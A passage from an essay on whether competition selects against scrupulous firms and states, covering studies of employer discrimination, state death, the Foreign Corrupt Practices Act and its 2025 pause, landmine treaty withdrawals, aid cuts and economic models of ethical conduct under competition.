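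Discrimination has lasted longer than Arrow's sentence would suggest. Pager lists several explanations from economists, including hiring through segregated networks, poor information and the cost of searching for staff. Employers may also use race as a rough guide to productivity. If that guide is accurate on average, using it costs them nothing and competition does not put them at a disadvantage. If customers share the prejudice, their extra business may offset the cost of discriminating.

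### Austrian start-ups and New York employers

For decades hardly anyone tested the prediction directly, because discrimination is difficult to measure. Pager describes a 2002 study of American factories by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske. Factories that employed more women were more profitable, especially where they had market power, as Becker would have expected. But over five years these factories did not grow faster than the others, and there was no matching pattern in changes of ownership, so higher profits had not yet led to selection.

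Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, used Austrian social security records, which cover every private-sector employee, to follow 29,935 firms that opened between 1978 and 2003 and had at least five workers in their first year. They left out construction, tourism and public administration. The records don't show employers' prejudice, so as a proxy for it they used the share of women among a firm's staff after a year, compared with the industry average. They then compared how quickly firms closed, controlling for size, wages, workers' age, region and several other features.

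Firms in the bottom quarter for share of women closed at a rate about a fifth higher than firms in the middle. Weber and Zulehner convert this into about 18 months less in business, compared with a median of 6.25 years. Firms with an unusually high share of women did no better or worse than those in the middle. The effect was stronger among larger firms, which fits the theory, because a firm with five employees can easily end up with four men by chance.

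A low share of women may reflect something other than prejudice. To check whether a firm's technology could explain the result, Weber and Zulehner looked at firms that hired more men only because more men were looking for work locally. The estimates were similar but much less precise. Weber and Zulehner could not rule out that prejudiced managers are simply worse managers.

Selection removed prejudiced firms slowly. Only about 7,800 of the firms are known to have closed, because the other 74% were still open at the end of 2006 or had left the records in some other way. Averaged over all the years observed, about 3% of the firms closed each year. If unprejudiced firms close at 3% a year and prejudiced ones at 3.6%, a group that starts out 25% prejudiced is still 22% prejudiced after 25 years. New prejudiced firms also keep opening, which is why discrimination never disappears in Weber and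 Zulehner's model.

In the later, published version, *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2014) found that prejudiced firms disappeared faster in industries with more competition. Both versions also report that firms that began with very few women and lasted five years hired more of them over that time. The two economists interpret this as employers learning what their prejudice cost. Some of the change may be statistical, since a firm that had few women by chance would tend to move back towards the average anyway.

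The pay gap in Austria as a whole narrowed only slowly. The 2009 version cites a comparison in which Austrian women earned about 17% less than comparable men in 1983 and 14% less in 1997. Laws and attitudes were also changing, so competition may not have caused even that three-point drop.

The sociologist Pager measured discrimination by experiment. In 2004, teams of three young men, one white, one Latino and one black, applied in person for the same jobs at 170 New York businesses. Pager and her colleagues had chosen men who were alike in age, looks and manner, and their CVs were matched. The white applicants got a callback or an offer in 31% of cases, the Latino applicants in 25% and the black applicants in 15%. Pager later traced 139 of the employers in a business directory and checked which were still listed in 2010, after the financial crisis.

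Of the 33 employers that had favoured the other applicants over the black one, 36% had closed, compared with 17% of the other 106. The gap remained when Pager allowed for the size of the business, its sales or its industry.

These percentages are based on 12 closures in one group and 18 in the other. If three of the twelve had stayed open, the figure would have been 27%, and the gap could easily have been chance. One visit from one team is also a rough measure of how an employer usually behaves. Pager does not claim that discrimination caused the closures. Employers who hire on gut feeling may also invest on gut feeling, so discrimination may be a sign of poor management rather than the cause of failure. But a severe recession also closes some well-run businesses, which would tend to hide a real effect.

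Even if discrimination caused the extra closures, they did not clear discriminators out of the market. Discriminators made up 24% of the sample in 2004 and 19% of the businesses still open in 2010, after six years that included the worst recession in decades. The Austrian and New York results both support Becker on the direction of the effect, but both are far from the long-run outcome Arrow described, in which only the least prejudiced firms remain.

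The results may also overstate how strongly competition selects against firms with moral scruples. If prejudiced employers also tend to have bad judgement, their firms fail partly for that reason, and not only because prejudice costs them money. There is no obvious reason to expect a firm that refuses to employ children to be badly run in other ways. Its owner also usually knows that the scruple costs money and can plan for it, whereas the prejudiced employers in Weber and Zulehner's model do not know what their prejudice costs until they see their profits.

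### States that do not copy

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. With no government above them, states have to look after themselves. States that do this badly fall behind or expose themselves to danger, and the others copy whatever works. Waltz therefore expected competitors to grow alike. He mentions Admiral Tirpitz, who persuaded Germany to build a battleship fleet around 1900 by arguing that it could challenge Britain at sea only with ships and methods like Britain's.

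Another of Waltz's examples is the Soviet state, which tried to hold on to its principles but survived by adapting. After the revolution of 1917 the Bolsheviks rejected ordinary diplomacy, and Trotsky said that as foreign minister he would issue some proclamations and close the ministry. But Russia needed help from other countries, and by 1922 Lenin was telling his envoy to the Genoa conference to "avoid big words". The envoy then made a deal with Germany, whose government was an ideological enemy.

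The argument also applies to moral commitments. A state that refuses on principle to conscript its citizens, but borders one that uses conscription, must accept a smaller army, find allies or give up the principle. Waltz's theory predicts that the refusal will put the state at a disadvantage, but not which of these it will do. He also noticed that firms die often but states rarely do, which is an important difference between his two cases.

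### State death since 1816

Tanisha Fazal set out to measure how rarely states die, counting a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of students' notes on Fazal's 2004 article, gives 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. That is about a quarter of states in 187 years, while Pager's New York sample lost 22% of its businesses in six years.

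Fazal begins *State Death* with a figure that sounds much worse. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The two figures are compatible because the 202 states include many that were founded later. Those states have had less time to die, and much of that time came after 1945, when conquest had become rare.

Selection for strength would require weak states to die more often than strong ones. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found only a tenuous link between power and survival, and found that location mattered much more. Fazal argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, so each has a reason to take it even if both would rather leave it alone. Because of this collective action problem, a buffer state may die even if it has done nothing wrong.

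If location decides which states die, state death does little to sort states by their principles, because a scrupulous buffer state and a ruthless one run much the same risk. Geography cannot be the only cause, and the evidence is still thin. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), who also stress geography and territory, wrote in *When States Die* that political scientists had yet to study the causes of state death adequately.

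Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has supported and, where necessary, enforced. Under this norm, a state whose moral commitments put it at a disadvantage may lose trade or influence, but it is unlikely to cease to exist. Nuclear weapons and the falling value of captured land could also explain the decline, since both date from roughly the same period. Fazal warns that violent state death might become common again if American power or preferences changed.

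### What competition does inside states

States seldom die, so competition between them must work mainly by changing those that survive. *Technological Change and the International System* tests part of this over two hundred years. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among several states than when a few states held most of it. The paper's explanation is that leaders facing many serious rivals worry more about attack or coercion, so they accept policies that speed up adoption. This concerns technology rather than morals, but it suggests that the pressure on states to copy each other rises and falls. Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade fits the pattern, since Britain was far ahead of its rivals for most of that time.

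Institutions can spread in the same way as technology. Spruyt's *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994) explains why states with fixed borders and a single ruler won out over other ways of organising power in Europe, such as leagues of trading cities. Their rulers could standardise weights and measures, which helped trade, and trade paid for war. The advantage came from how these states were organised, and it took effect over centuries.

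Competition can push states in different directions, though. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* challenges the familiar claim that war makes states more centralised. In its analysis, competition produces larger but more decentralised empires in thinly populated systems of states, and larger, more centralised states in dense systems. Even in dense systems, it speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to prefer governing directly. The paper also questions whether outside threats drive rulers to extract more taxes, because rulers competing with rivals at home want as much revenue as they can get even without a foreign threat.

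MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2024 that competition shapes how states organise themselves internally over the long run. If they are right, a moral commitment is safest when it also makes a state stronger, and a change in technology could remove that advantage. A right to free speech, for example, might survive for centuries because open societies invent more, then become a burden if invention no longer depended on it.

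Allan Dafoe, one of the three, had earlier named this mechanism military–economic adaptationism in work on whether technology determines the course of history. People and governments choose which technologies and institutions to adopt, but military and economic competition eliminates some of those choices, and over a long period the choices that survive follow a narrower path than people intended. Historians can be right to find free choice in a single invention or decade and very little of it over several centuries.

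It is hard to know how long selection takes. If competition needs several centuries to remove a commitment, something else, such as a change in beliefs or in the burden of the commitment, will often determine its survival first. The theory then describes a real pressure but is little help in predicting what any particular state will do. It would help more if competition became faster, or if the penalty for falling behind became final, as it was for states that their neighbours conquered before 1945.

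## 1977 to 2026: bribery, landmines and aid as costly rules for states

In 1977 the United States forbade its companies to bribe foreign officials, when no other country did. In 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines. Many rich countries have also accepted a 1970 United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, though few have met it. Since 2025 some governments have weakened each of these commitments, often citing competition with other states. None of these states has ceased to exist or been conquered by a rival, so the cases are evidence about how states adapt and cannot show whether scrupulous states disappear.

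### An American law without followers

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act prohibits companies with American ties from giving anything of value to foreign officials, parties or candidates to win business. It also requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accounts that would expose a secret fund for bribes. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), it was the first law against bribing foreign officials.

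*Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) traces the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act to the crackdown on political corruption that followed Watergate. Several senators thought the act would give the United States more leverage to win a treaty. Some legislators expected other countries to copy it, much as Parliament had wrongly expected other countries to follow its 1807 ban on the slave trade. But Germany, Britain and other exporters went on letting their companies pay bribes abroad and deduct them from taxable income. Some governments had embassy staff help companies work out which officials to pay.

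American firms that sold aircraft, weapons or power stations to foreign governments complained most. In a 1981 survey by Congress's audit office, more than 30% of companies with foreign business named the act's bribery ban as a cause of lost sales. The companies had an interest in saying so, since many wanted Congress to repeal or soften the law.

Presidents responded by leaving the act in place but seldom enforcing it. Between 1977 and 1996 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices listed companies, brought a combined 40 cases, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. Brewster regards this as a deliberate way to limit the law's cost to American business.

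The political scientist Ellen Gutterman argues that the ban also survived because no politician could defend a vote for bribery. Brewster agrees that moral feeling mattered but doubts it would have been enough if prosecutors had made the law expensive for companies. Nobody can test this, because Congress never had to choose between repealing the act and enforcing it hard against American companies alone.

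### How much business the ban cost

Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found that four indicators of American business activity in countries where bribery was common all fell sharply after the United States banned foreign bribery in 1977. Hines concluded that the ban had weakened American firms without much reducing the role of bribery. If that is right, foreign rivals took the business and officials kept collecting bribes.

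Arbatskaya and Mialon (2017) review later studies in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* and call the results mixed. Shang-Jin Wei found in 2000 that American investors avoided corrupt countries no more than investors from other rich countries did. Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra found in 2008 that they did avoid them, but only after other countries had agreed to a similar ban in 1997. Hines's result is also hard to reconcile with how rarely the law was enforced. Prosecutors used it about twice a year, so companies had little reason to comply unless their executives took even a small risk of prison seriously or obeyed simply because it was the law.

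Arbatskaya and Mialon built a model of what a one-sided ban does. Two firms compete for a government contract, and each can spend money on a better offer and on bribes. The official gives bribes a weight *α* between 0 and 1, which measures how corrupt the country is. A firm's influence is

(spending on the offer)^(1−*α*) × (bribes)^*α*

and its chance of winning is its influence divided by the influence of both firms together. The law raises the cost of bribing, because each dollar of bribes now brings a risk of fines. If the firms are otherwise equal and the law multiplies the American firm's cost of bribing by *m*, its chance of winning falls from one half to 1/(1 + *m*^*α*).

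The table applies the model to a made-up $100 million contract, with *α* at one half and a law that doubles the cost of bribing.

| | No law | Law binds the American firm only | Law binds both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firm's chance of winning | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| American firm's bribes | $12.5m | $6.1m | $6.3m |
| Rival's bribes | $12.5m | $12.1m | $6.3m |
| Each firm's spending on its offer | $12.5m | $12.1m | $12.5m |

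The one-sided law halves the American firm's bribes, lowers its chance of winning by nine percentage points and barely changes what the rival pays. When the same law binds both firms, bribery halves and neither firm's chance of winning falls. The disadvantage from a one-sided law grows with corruption, and at an *α* of 0.8 the American firm's chance drops to 36%. If the American firm can make an equally good offer at half the cost, a one-sided law lowers its chance from 59% to 50%, and the rival bribes slightly more because the contest is closer.

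The model assumes that the law only makes bribery more expensive, which suits a firm that would bribe if it were cheap enough. In the model, a firm that refused on principle to pay bribes would have no influence and would never win, however good its offer. Real officials do not decide on bribes alone. According to Brewster, General Electric, Boeing and Merck came to believe that refusing to bribe was good for business, and they asked for stronger enforcement at home and abroad.

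That belief may not hold for most firms. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *Foreign Bribery*, studied all 143 American enforcement actions for foreign bribery against publicly traded companies. Most of the companies had not also committed accounting fraud, and for those, the projects won through bribes were worth having on average, even after the penalties. Bribing companies that were never caught presumably did better still, since they paid no penalties. Refusing to bribe remained a costly commitment for many firms even with a law against bribery.

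### A common rule with one main enforcer

American governments spent twenty years looking for a treaty against bribery. Talks at the United Nations in the 1970s broke down over Cold War politics and over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In trade negotiations, other countries did not accept that bribery was a trade issue, and later they wanted better access to the American market in return for a rule. These demands suggest that these countries, unlike the Staffordshire potters, did not see themselves as trapped in a competition they wanted to escape.

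Opinion in those countries then turned against bribery. In the 1960s scholars such as Samuel Huntington had argued that bribes could help poor countries develop by getting round rigid bureaucracies. By the 1990s economists had evidence that corruption damaged development, and in 1996 the World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, called it a "cancer". Bribery scandals in Germany, France and other European countries made it awkward for governments to look soft on corruption. Britain, France and Germany still resisted a treaty on economic grounds, but the scandals and lobbying by business groups and the campaign group Transparency International led them to join.

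The Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in February 1999. Countries that join the convention must make bribing foreign officials a crime and set accounting rules against hidden payments. They also review one another's enforcement.

Brewster reported in 2014 that well over half of the members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had never prosecuted one of their own citizens or companies for foreign bribery. Enforcement increased most in the United States, which brought 428 cases between 1997 and 2016. Many of the targets were foreign companies with shares or business in the United States, and by 2016 these had paid seven of the ten largest penalties, including $800 million from Germany's Siemens and $772 million from France's Alstom. Brewster argues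 that prosecutors could be this tough only because the convention had persuaded foreign governments to accept American cases against their companies and to help with evidence. As with the treaties against the slave trade, one powerful state did most of the enforcing but needed the consent of others.

The timing leaves room for doubt about how much the convention contributed. Goldman and Zeume, in *Who Benefits from Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, count only $133 million in fines from 1977 to 2003, compared with $24.6 billion from 2004 to 2018. Fines rose sharply at least six years after the convention and soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave prosecutors new tools against corporate fraud. Brewster also gives that act some of the credit.

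There is less evidence on whether companies paid fewer bribes. Cuervo-Cazurra's finding suggests that the shared rule changed where American companies invested, which the one-sided rule had not done. But a company that leaves a corrupt country may leave its contracts to a competitor from a country outside the convention, in which case the officials lose nothing. Brewster says only that prosecutions have arguably lowered corruption in some sectors.

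Britain tested the convention in 2006. Its Serious Fraud Office was investigating whether the arms company BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials, and Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism and to abandon a purchase of Typhoon fighter jets. In December the office dropped the inquiry. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament that the decision was based on national security and that commercial interests had played no part. The convention forbids members to let either their economic interests or their relations with another state influence such a case. The High Court ruled against the decision in 2008, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned that ruling.

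Rivalry and domestic politics are hard to separate here because the Saudi threat involved both. France had its own fighter to sell, so Britain could expect to lose the order to a competitor, and British workers would have lost jobs. But a government with no arms industry would still have worried about losing Saudi intelligence. Britain's retreat did not last. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements and paid $400 million, and that year Parliament passed a new Bribery Act, stricter in some respects than the American law.

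### The American pause of 2025

Donald Trump called the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act "a horrible law" on television in 2012 and said it put the country at "a huge disadvantage". On 10 February 2025, as president, he signed an order that stopped new investigations for 180 days unless the attorney general made an exception. *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (Federal Register, 2025) justifies the pause by competition between states. According to the order, American security depends on American companies gaining advantages in critical minerals, deep-water ports and other assets, and excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security".

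The argument fitted the 1980s better than 2025. A one-sided ban puts American firms at a disadvantage, as the middle column of the table shows, but by 2025 American prosecutors had spent two decades pursuing those firms' foreign rivals as well. In 2016, by Arbatskaya and Mialon's count, foreign companies paid more than $2.5 billion in fines under the act and American companies less than $500 million. Stopping new cases therefore also relieved foreign firms that bribed. Domestic politics explains the timing of the halt much better than foreign competition does. Competition had not changed suddenly between 2024 and 2025, but the United States had a new president, who had held the same opinion for at least thirteen years.

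The pause ended in June 2025, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines. *DOJ Announces New Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement Guidelines* (Anders, Savarese and Flodr, 2025) reports that their stated aims are to reduce undue burdens on American companies abroad and to concentrate on conduct that harms American interests. *New DOJ FCPA guidance focused on vindicating US interests abroad* (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2025) identifies protecting fair opportunities for American companies as a leading factor in choosing cases. Prosecutors now have more reason to pursue a foreign firm that bribed its way past an American bidder than an American firm that did the same to a foreign bidder. If they choose cases that way, foreign governments may become less willing to hand over evidence, and Brewster thinks American enforcement depends on their help.

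Enforcement has continued at a low level. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counts seven Justice Department actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, and none by the SEC. That was the least activity since the firm began tracking it in 2010. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) found no new SEC actions under the act by mid-July 2026.

The Justice Department has also tried to drop some older cases. In May 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, whom prosecutors had accused of joining a scheme to pay about $265 million in bribes for solar contracts. It argued that India could handle the matter better, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). Other cases have gone ahead. In July the department announced a settlement with the Scoular Company, an American agricultural business, and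 in October two former executives pleaded guilty over bribes in Latin America, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) describes the first case under a 2023 law aimed at foreign officials who demand bribes, which prosecutors brought in November.

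Europe has so far moved towards stricter enforcement and penalties since the United States, the largest enforcer, relaxed its rules, which is the opposite of what competitive pressure should produce. Miller & Chevalier describe a British settlement in May 2026 in which Ultra Electronics agreed to pay £10 million in fines over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria, and a European Union directive from April that sets common minimum penalties for corruption. A German bill would raise the maximum fine from €10 million to €40 million for a company whose manager deliberately commits an offence. The American government itself still objects to lax rules elsewhere. In July 2026 it put a 25% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly, it said, because Brazil did too little against bribery. European governments may yet relax their rules too. Less than two years have passed, and a law drafted before 2025 can take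 that long to adopt.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 prohibits its members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, which go on killing civilians long after a war. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so the convention always bound members that border Russia without binding Russia itself. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any European Union country, joined only in 2012, and Poland ratified the same year.

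In March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They said that the threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the United Nations.

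| Country | Notice to the United Nations | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Rivalry explains these withdrawals far better than it explains the American pause. Five countries with different governments and party systems made the same decision within months, and all of them border Russia or its ally Belarus. Their parliaments largely agreed on it, and Finland's voted 157 to 18. Waltz expected states to copy the methods of dangerous competitors, and these five states recovered the right to use a weapon that Russia had laid across Ukraine in enormous numbers. They could not have negotiated a common rule with Russia instead, because Russia preferred to keep its mines whatever its neighbours did.

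Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, and its government had helped to create the ban and hosted the talks that produced the text, so leaving would have hurt its reputation more. The pressure alone therefore did not determine whether a state left. It is also not certain that the ban weakened the five governments' defences as much as they believed. Campaigners against mines and the International Committee of the Red Cross dispute that mines are useful enough militarily to justify the harm they do to civilians, while the governments answer that mines slow an attacker cheaply on a long border. If the campaigners are right, the five gave up a rule that did them little harm because they thought it did them a great deal, as the American legislatures did with child labour.

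Under the Ottawa Convention, if a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine, a member since 2006, announced in mid-2025 that it would suspend its obligations instead, although the convention does not provide for suspension. The five other states gave notice of withdrawal while at peace.

### Aid for defence

On 25 February 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% in 2027, to help fund a rise in defence spending to 2.5%. A 2015 law had set the aid target at 0.7%, and an earlier government had cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 because of the cost of the pandemic. Anneliese Dodds, the minister for international development, resigned three days after the announcement.

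Starmer wanted a larger military budget because of Russia's war and American demands that Europe pay for its own defence, but these pressures do not explain why the money came from aid. His party had promised before the election not to raise the rates of income tax, national insurance or value-added tax, and its fiscal rules limited borrowing. People who benefit from British aid mostly live abroad and cannot vote in Britain. The cut will free up about 0.2% of national income, or roughly £6 billion a year, which the government could also have raised through taxes. Denmark has increased its defence spending faster than Britain while keeping its aid near 0.7% of national income.

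Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade for longer than its commitment on aid, and by Kaufmann and Pape's estimate the campaign took more than three times the share of national income that aid took before Starmer's cut. Governing parties needed the abolitionists' votes, but British governments do not depend on supporters of foreign aid in the same way, so aid was easier to cut.

Many donors are cutting aid at once, for different reasons. Aid from the OECD's main donors fell 7.1% in real terms in 2024, to $212 billion, or 0.33% of their combined national income. In June 2025 the OECD expected a further fall of 9% to 17% that year. The largest cut came from the United States, which closed its aid agency in July 2025. The Trump administration defended the closure mainly by arguing that much of the spending was wasteful or did not serve American interests. It did not need the money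 to keep up with a rival. Some critics argued that closing the agency would help China win influence in poor countries. If they are right, aid gave the United States influence that helped offset its cost, and the government chose to give that up.

### Races down and races up

States also compete for companies. Brandeis described how New York loosened its company law to stop businesses leaving for New Jersey. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the SEC, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* that Delaware, which had by then taken New Jersey's place, was leading a "race for the bottom". He said the state let managers weaken shareholders' rights because it depended on the fees that companies paid for their charters. He proposed minimum federal standards for all states.

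Ralph Winter, another law professor, objected in 1977 that shareholders can protect themselves. If Delaware's laws let managers cheat them, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and those companies would find it harder to raise money and be easier to take over. Competition would then push states towards laws that investors like. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth a little more than similar companies elsewhere, which supports Winter's argument. Guhan Subramanian later found that the advantage was limited to smaller firms and had vanished by the late 1990s.

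Winter's argument depends on the people harmed by a lax law being the same people whose money the company needs. Shareholders can sell their shares if a company mistreats them, but child workers and citizens of a country whose officials take bribes have no shares to sell. Even shareholders may have less power than Winter supposed. In 2024 Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025 Delaware passed a law that made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals that favour a controlling owner. The law's supporters hoped it would stop other companies from leaving.

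The political scientist David Vogel described races toward stricter rules in *Trading Up* (1995). California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met its limits to keep selling in such a large market. Having paid for the technology, they had reason to want the same limits in places where their competitors had not yet paid for it. German carmakers that sold many cars in the United States therefore supported strict European limits, while French and Italian carmakers that sold few there opposed them.

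Vogel's mechanism needs a large market and a rule that applies to whatever enters it. California's exhaust limits cover every car sold in the state, so a carmaker cannot avoid them by moving its factory. An owner can escape a limit on working hours by moving, because such limits usually cover only factories inside a country's borders. The American bribery law was at first more like a limit on working hours, since it mainly burdened American companies. It became more like California's exhaust limits once prosecutors used it against foreign companies that had listed shares in New York, because those companies would not give up American investors to keep their freedom to bribe.

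In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), the economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied workers' rights in more than a hundred countries from 1985 to 2002. After allowing for features such as income, they found that a country's labour standards moved with those in other countries, so its standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was strongest among countries whose standards were already low. Standards can also move together without countries competing, because the same recession or political ideas can affect them all. Statistical methods can reduce that problem but not remove it.

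Davies and Vadlamannati found the link more clearly in how governments treated workers in practice than in the laws they passed. A government under pressure from competitors can send fewer inspectors without changing its labour code, which a comparison of laws would miss. American presidents in the 1980s similarly left the bribery act unchanged but gave prosecutors few resources to enforce it.

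## 2004 to 2024: models and experiments on whether competition makes conduct worse

Davies and Vadlamannati compared whole countries, which differ in much more than how hard they compete. Economists have also tried to isolate the effect of competition, using models in which only competition changes and experiments in which some people compete and others don't. Nearly all of this work is about whether competitors behave worse, which is adaptation, and very little is about whether the scrupulous ones disappear.

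### Bribes, inflated profits and growth

Shleifer extended the argument about child labour to bribery. Suppose an importer owes $100,000 in duty and pays a customs officer $30,000 to overlook it. The importer saves $70,000 and can cut prices, so rivals must bribe too or lose business. Both the importer and the officer gain, so neither reports the bribe. If an official instead demands extra money for a permit that a firm is entitled to, the bribe raises the firm's costs and gives it a reason to complain.

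Bribes of the second type can still spread through competition for government jobs. In some countries senior officials sell posts to the highest bidder, and applicants who plan to collect bribes can outbid honest ones. This selection among officials can spread bribery even if no honest official ever becomes corrupt.

Shleifer argues that accounting tricks also helped companies survive during the technology boom of the late 1990s. A company that reported faster profit growth had a higher share price, which let it raise money cheaply and buy other companies with its own shares. A company with honest accounts and a lower share price was more likely to be bought.

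Even so, Shleifer expects competition to improve conduct in the long run because it drives innovation and growth, and richer people pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and as taxpayers who fund inspectors. Shleifer also agrees with the economist Benjamin Friedman that people's moral views become less tribal as they grow richer.

In this argument, competition lowers a factory owner's income now, while growth raises everyone's income over decades. A country may therefore end up with less child labour, even though the owners who refused to hire children at the beginning went out of business long before.

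### How competition can drop out of the equation

Shleifer assumes that owners buy less ethical conduct as their incomes fall. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, assume instead that owners give their conscience the same weight however little the business earns. Under this assumption, they find that stronger competition leaves conduct unchanged in many markets.

In a simple version of their model, a supplier chooses a price and a level of moral conduct to make the following as large as possible:

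(*p* − *c*(*a*) + *αW*(*a*)) × *D*(*p* + *φ*(*a*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The price of one unit |
| *a* | How scrupulous the supplier's conduct is |
| *c*(*a*) | The cost of making one unit, which may rise with *a* |
| *W*(*a*) | The good that scrupulous conduct does, per unit sold |
| *α* | The weight the supplier gives that good, compared with a dollar of profit |
| *φ*(*a*) | What the scruple costs the buyer, in money terms |
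| *D* | The number of units sold, which falls as *p* + *φ*(*a*) rises |

A patient who wants a false sick note gets less from a strict doctor, so *φ* rises with *a*. If buyers prefer ethical products, *φ* falls with *a*, and if they don't care or can't tell which products are ethical, *φ* stays at zero.

The supplier raises the price until a further small rise would no longer help. At that point the gain on units still sold equals the loss from customers who leave. Writing a prime for the effect of a small change, this gives

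*D* + (*p* − *c* + *αW*)*D′* = 0

The supplier also raises *a* until a little more would no longer help:

(*αW′* − *c′*)*D* + (*p* − *c* + *αW*)*D′φ′* = 0

The first equation says that (*p* − *c* + *αW*)*D′* is equal to −*D*. Putting that into the second gives (*αW′* − *c′* − *φ′*)*D* = 0, and therefore

*αW′*(*a*) = *c′*(*a*) + *φ′*(*a*)

Demand cancels out, along with any measure of how many rivals there are or how readily customers leave. For each unit, the supplier compares the satisfaction of behaving a little better with the extra cost to the firm and the buyer.

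Competition has two offsetting effects here. When there are more rivals, a supplier with a scruple loses more customers. But the rivals have also forced the price down, so the supplier loses less profit on each one.

Suppose a pair of shoes costs $8 to make with child workers and $10 with adults, and buyers cannot tell the difference. The owner would pay $3 a pair to avoid hiring children. Nobody buys above a ceiling price, and the factory sells 1,000 pairs for each dollar it charges below the ceiling. Cheaper rivals push the ceiling down. The table shows the best the owner can do with each workforce.

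| Ceiling | Adults: price and sales | Adults: profit | Adults: profit plus $3 a pair | Children: price and sales | Children: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $13.50, 6,500 pairs | $22,750 | $42,250 | $14.00, 6,000 pairs | $36,000 |
| $14 | $10.50, 3,500 pairs | $1,750 | $12,250 | $11.00, 3,000 pairs | $9,000 |
| $10.50 | $8.75, 1,750 pairs | −$2,188 | $3,063 | $9.25, 1,250 pairs | $1,563 |

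The owner prefers to hire adults in every row, because he would pay $3 a pair to avoid hiring children and adults add only $2 to the cost. An owner who would pay only $1 a pair would prefer children in every row. Competition changes the price, sales and profit, but it doesn't change whom either owner prefers to hire.

It does change how much the owner has left to invest. With a ceiling of $20, the factory earns 63% as much with adult workers as it would with children, and with a ceiling of $14 it earns 19% as much. Dewatripont and Tirole's result is therefore about adaptation, and selection could still remove an owner who never gives in. In an appendix, they conclude that ethical suppliers need not have a smaller market share, since they cut prices to take customers from less scrupulous rivals. The factory with adult workers also sells more pairs in every row of the table, but it does so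 by giving up profit it would need to grow.

The result also depends on how conscience works. If owners care less about children's welfare when they are poorer, as Shleifer supposes, then *α* falls when profit falls, and competition affects conduct again. Some people object to an act in itself, however many units it involves. A larger business makes this scruple more expensive to keep but no more satisfying. Competition then weakens the scruple if it makes each firm bigger, and strengthens it if it divides the market among more firms.

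### Fixed prices and firms that cannot lose money

Dewatripont and Tirole show that competition affects conduct when suppliers cannot change their prices. If the government sets a doctor's fee at $50 and each visit costs the doctor $20, the doctor loses $30 when a patient leaves because the doctor refused to write a false sick note. In a town with one doctor, refused patients have nowhere else to go, but in a town with ten, many will leave. Since the doctor cannot win them back by charging less, the only way left to compete is to be more lenient.

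For a market of similar firms with a fixed price, the condition becomes

(*αW′*(*a*) − *c′*(*a*)) / *φ′*(*a*) = *η* × (*p* − *c*)/*p*

Here *η* is the percentage of customers a firm would lose by raising its price 1%. Stronger competition raises *η*, which lowers *a* if buyers like lax conduct but improves conduct if they prefer ethical suppliers.

Raising the fixed price also makes conduct worse where buyers like laxity, because each customer then brings in more profit. The doctor, for example, loses $30 with each patient who leaves. Shleifer's point that Nike's large profits help it to refuse child labour is compatible with this, because Nike would keep most of its surplus after refusing.

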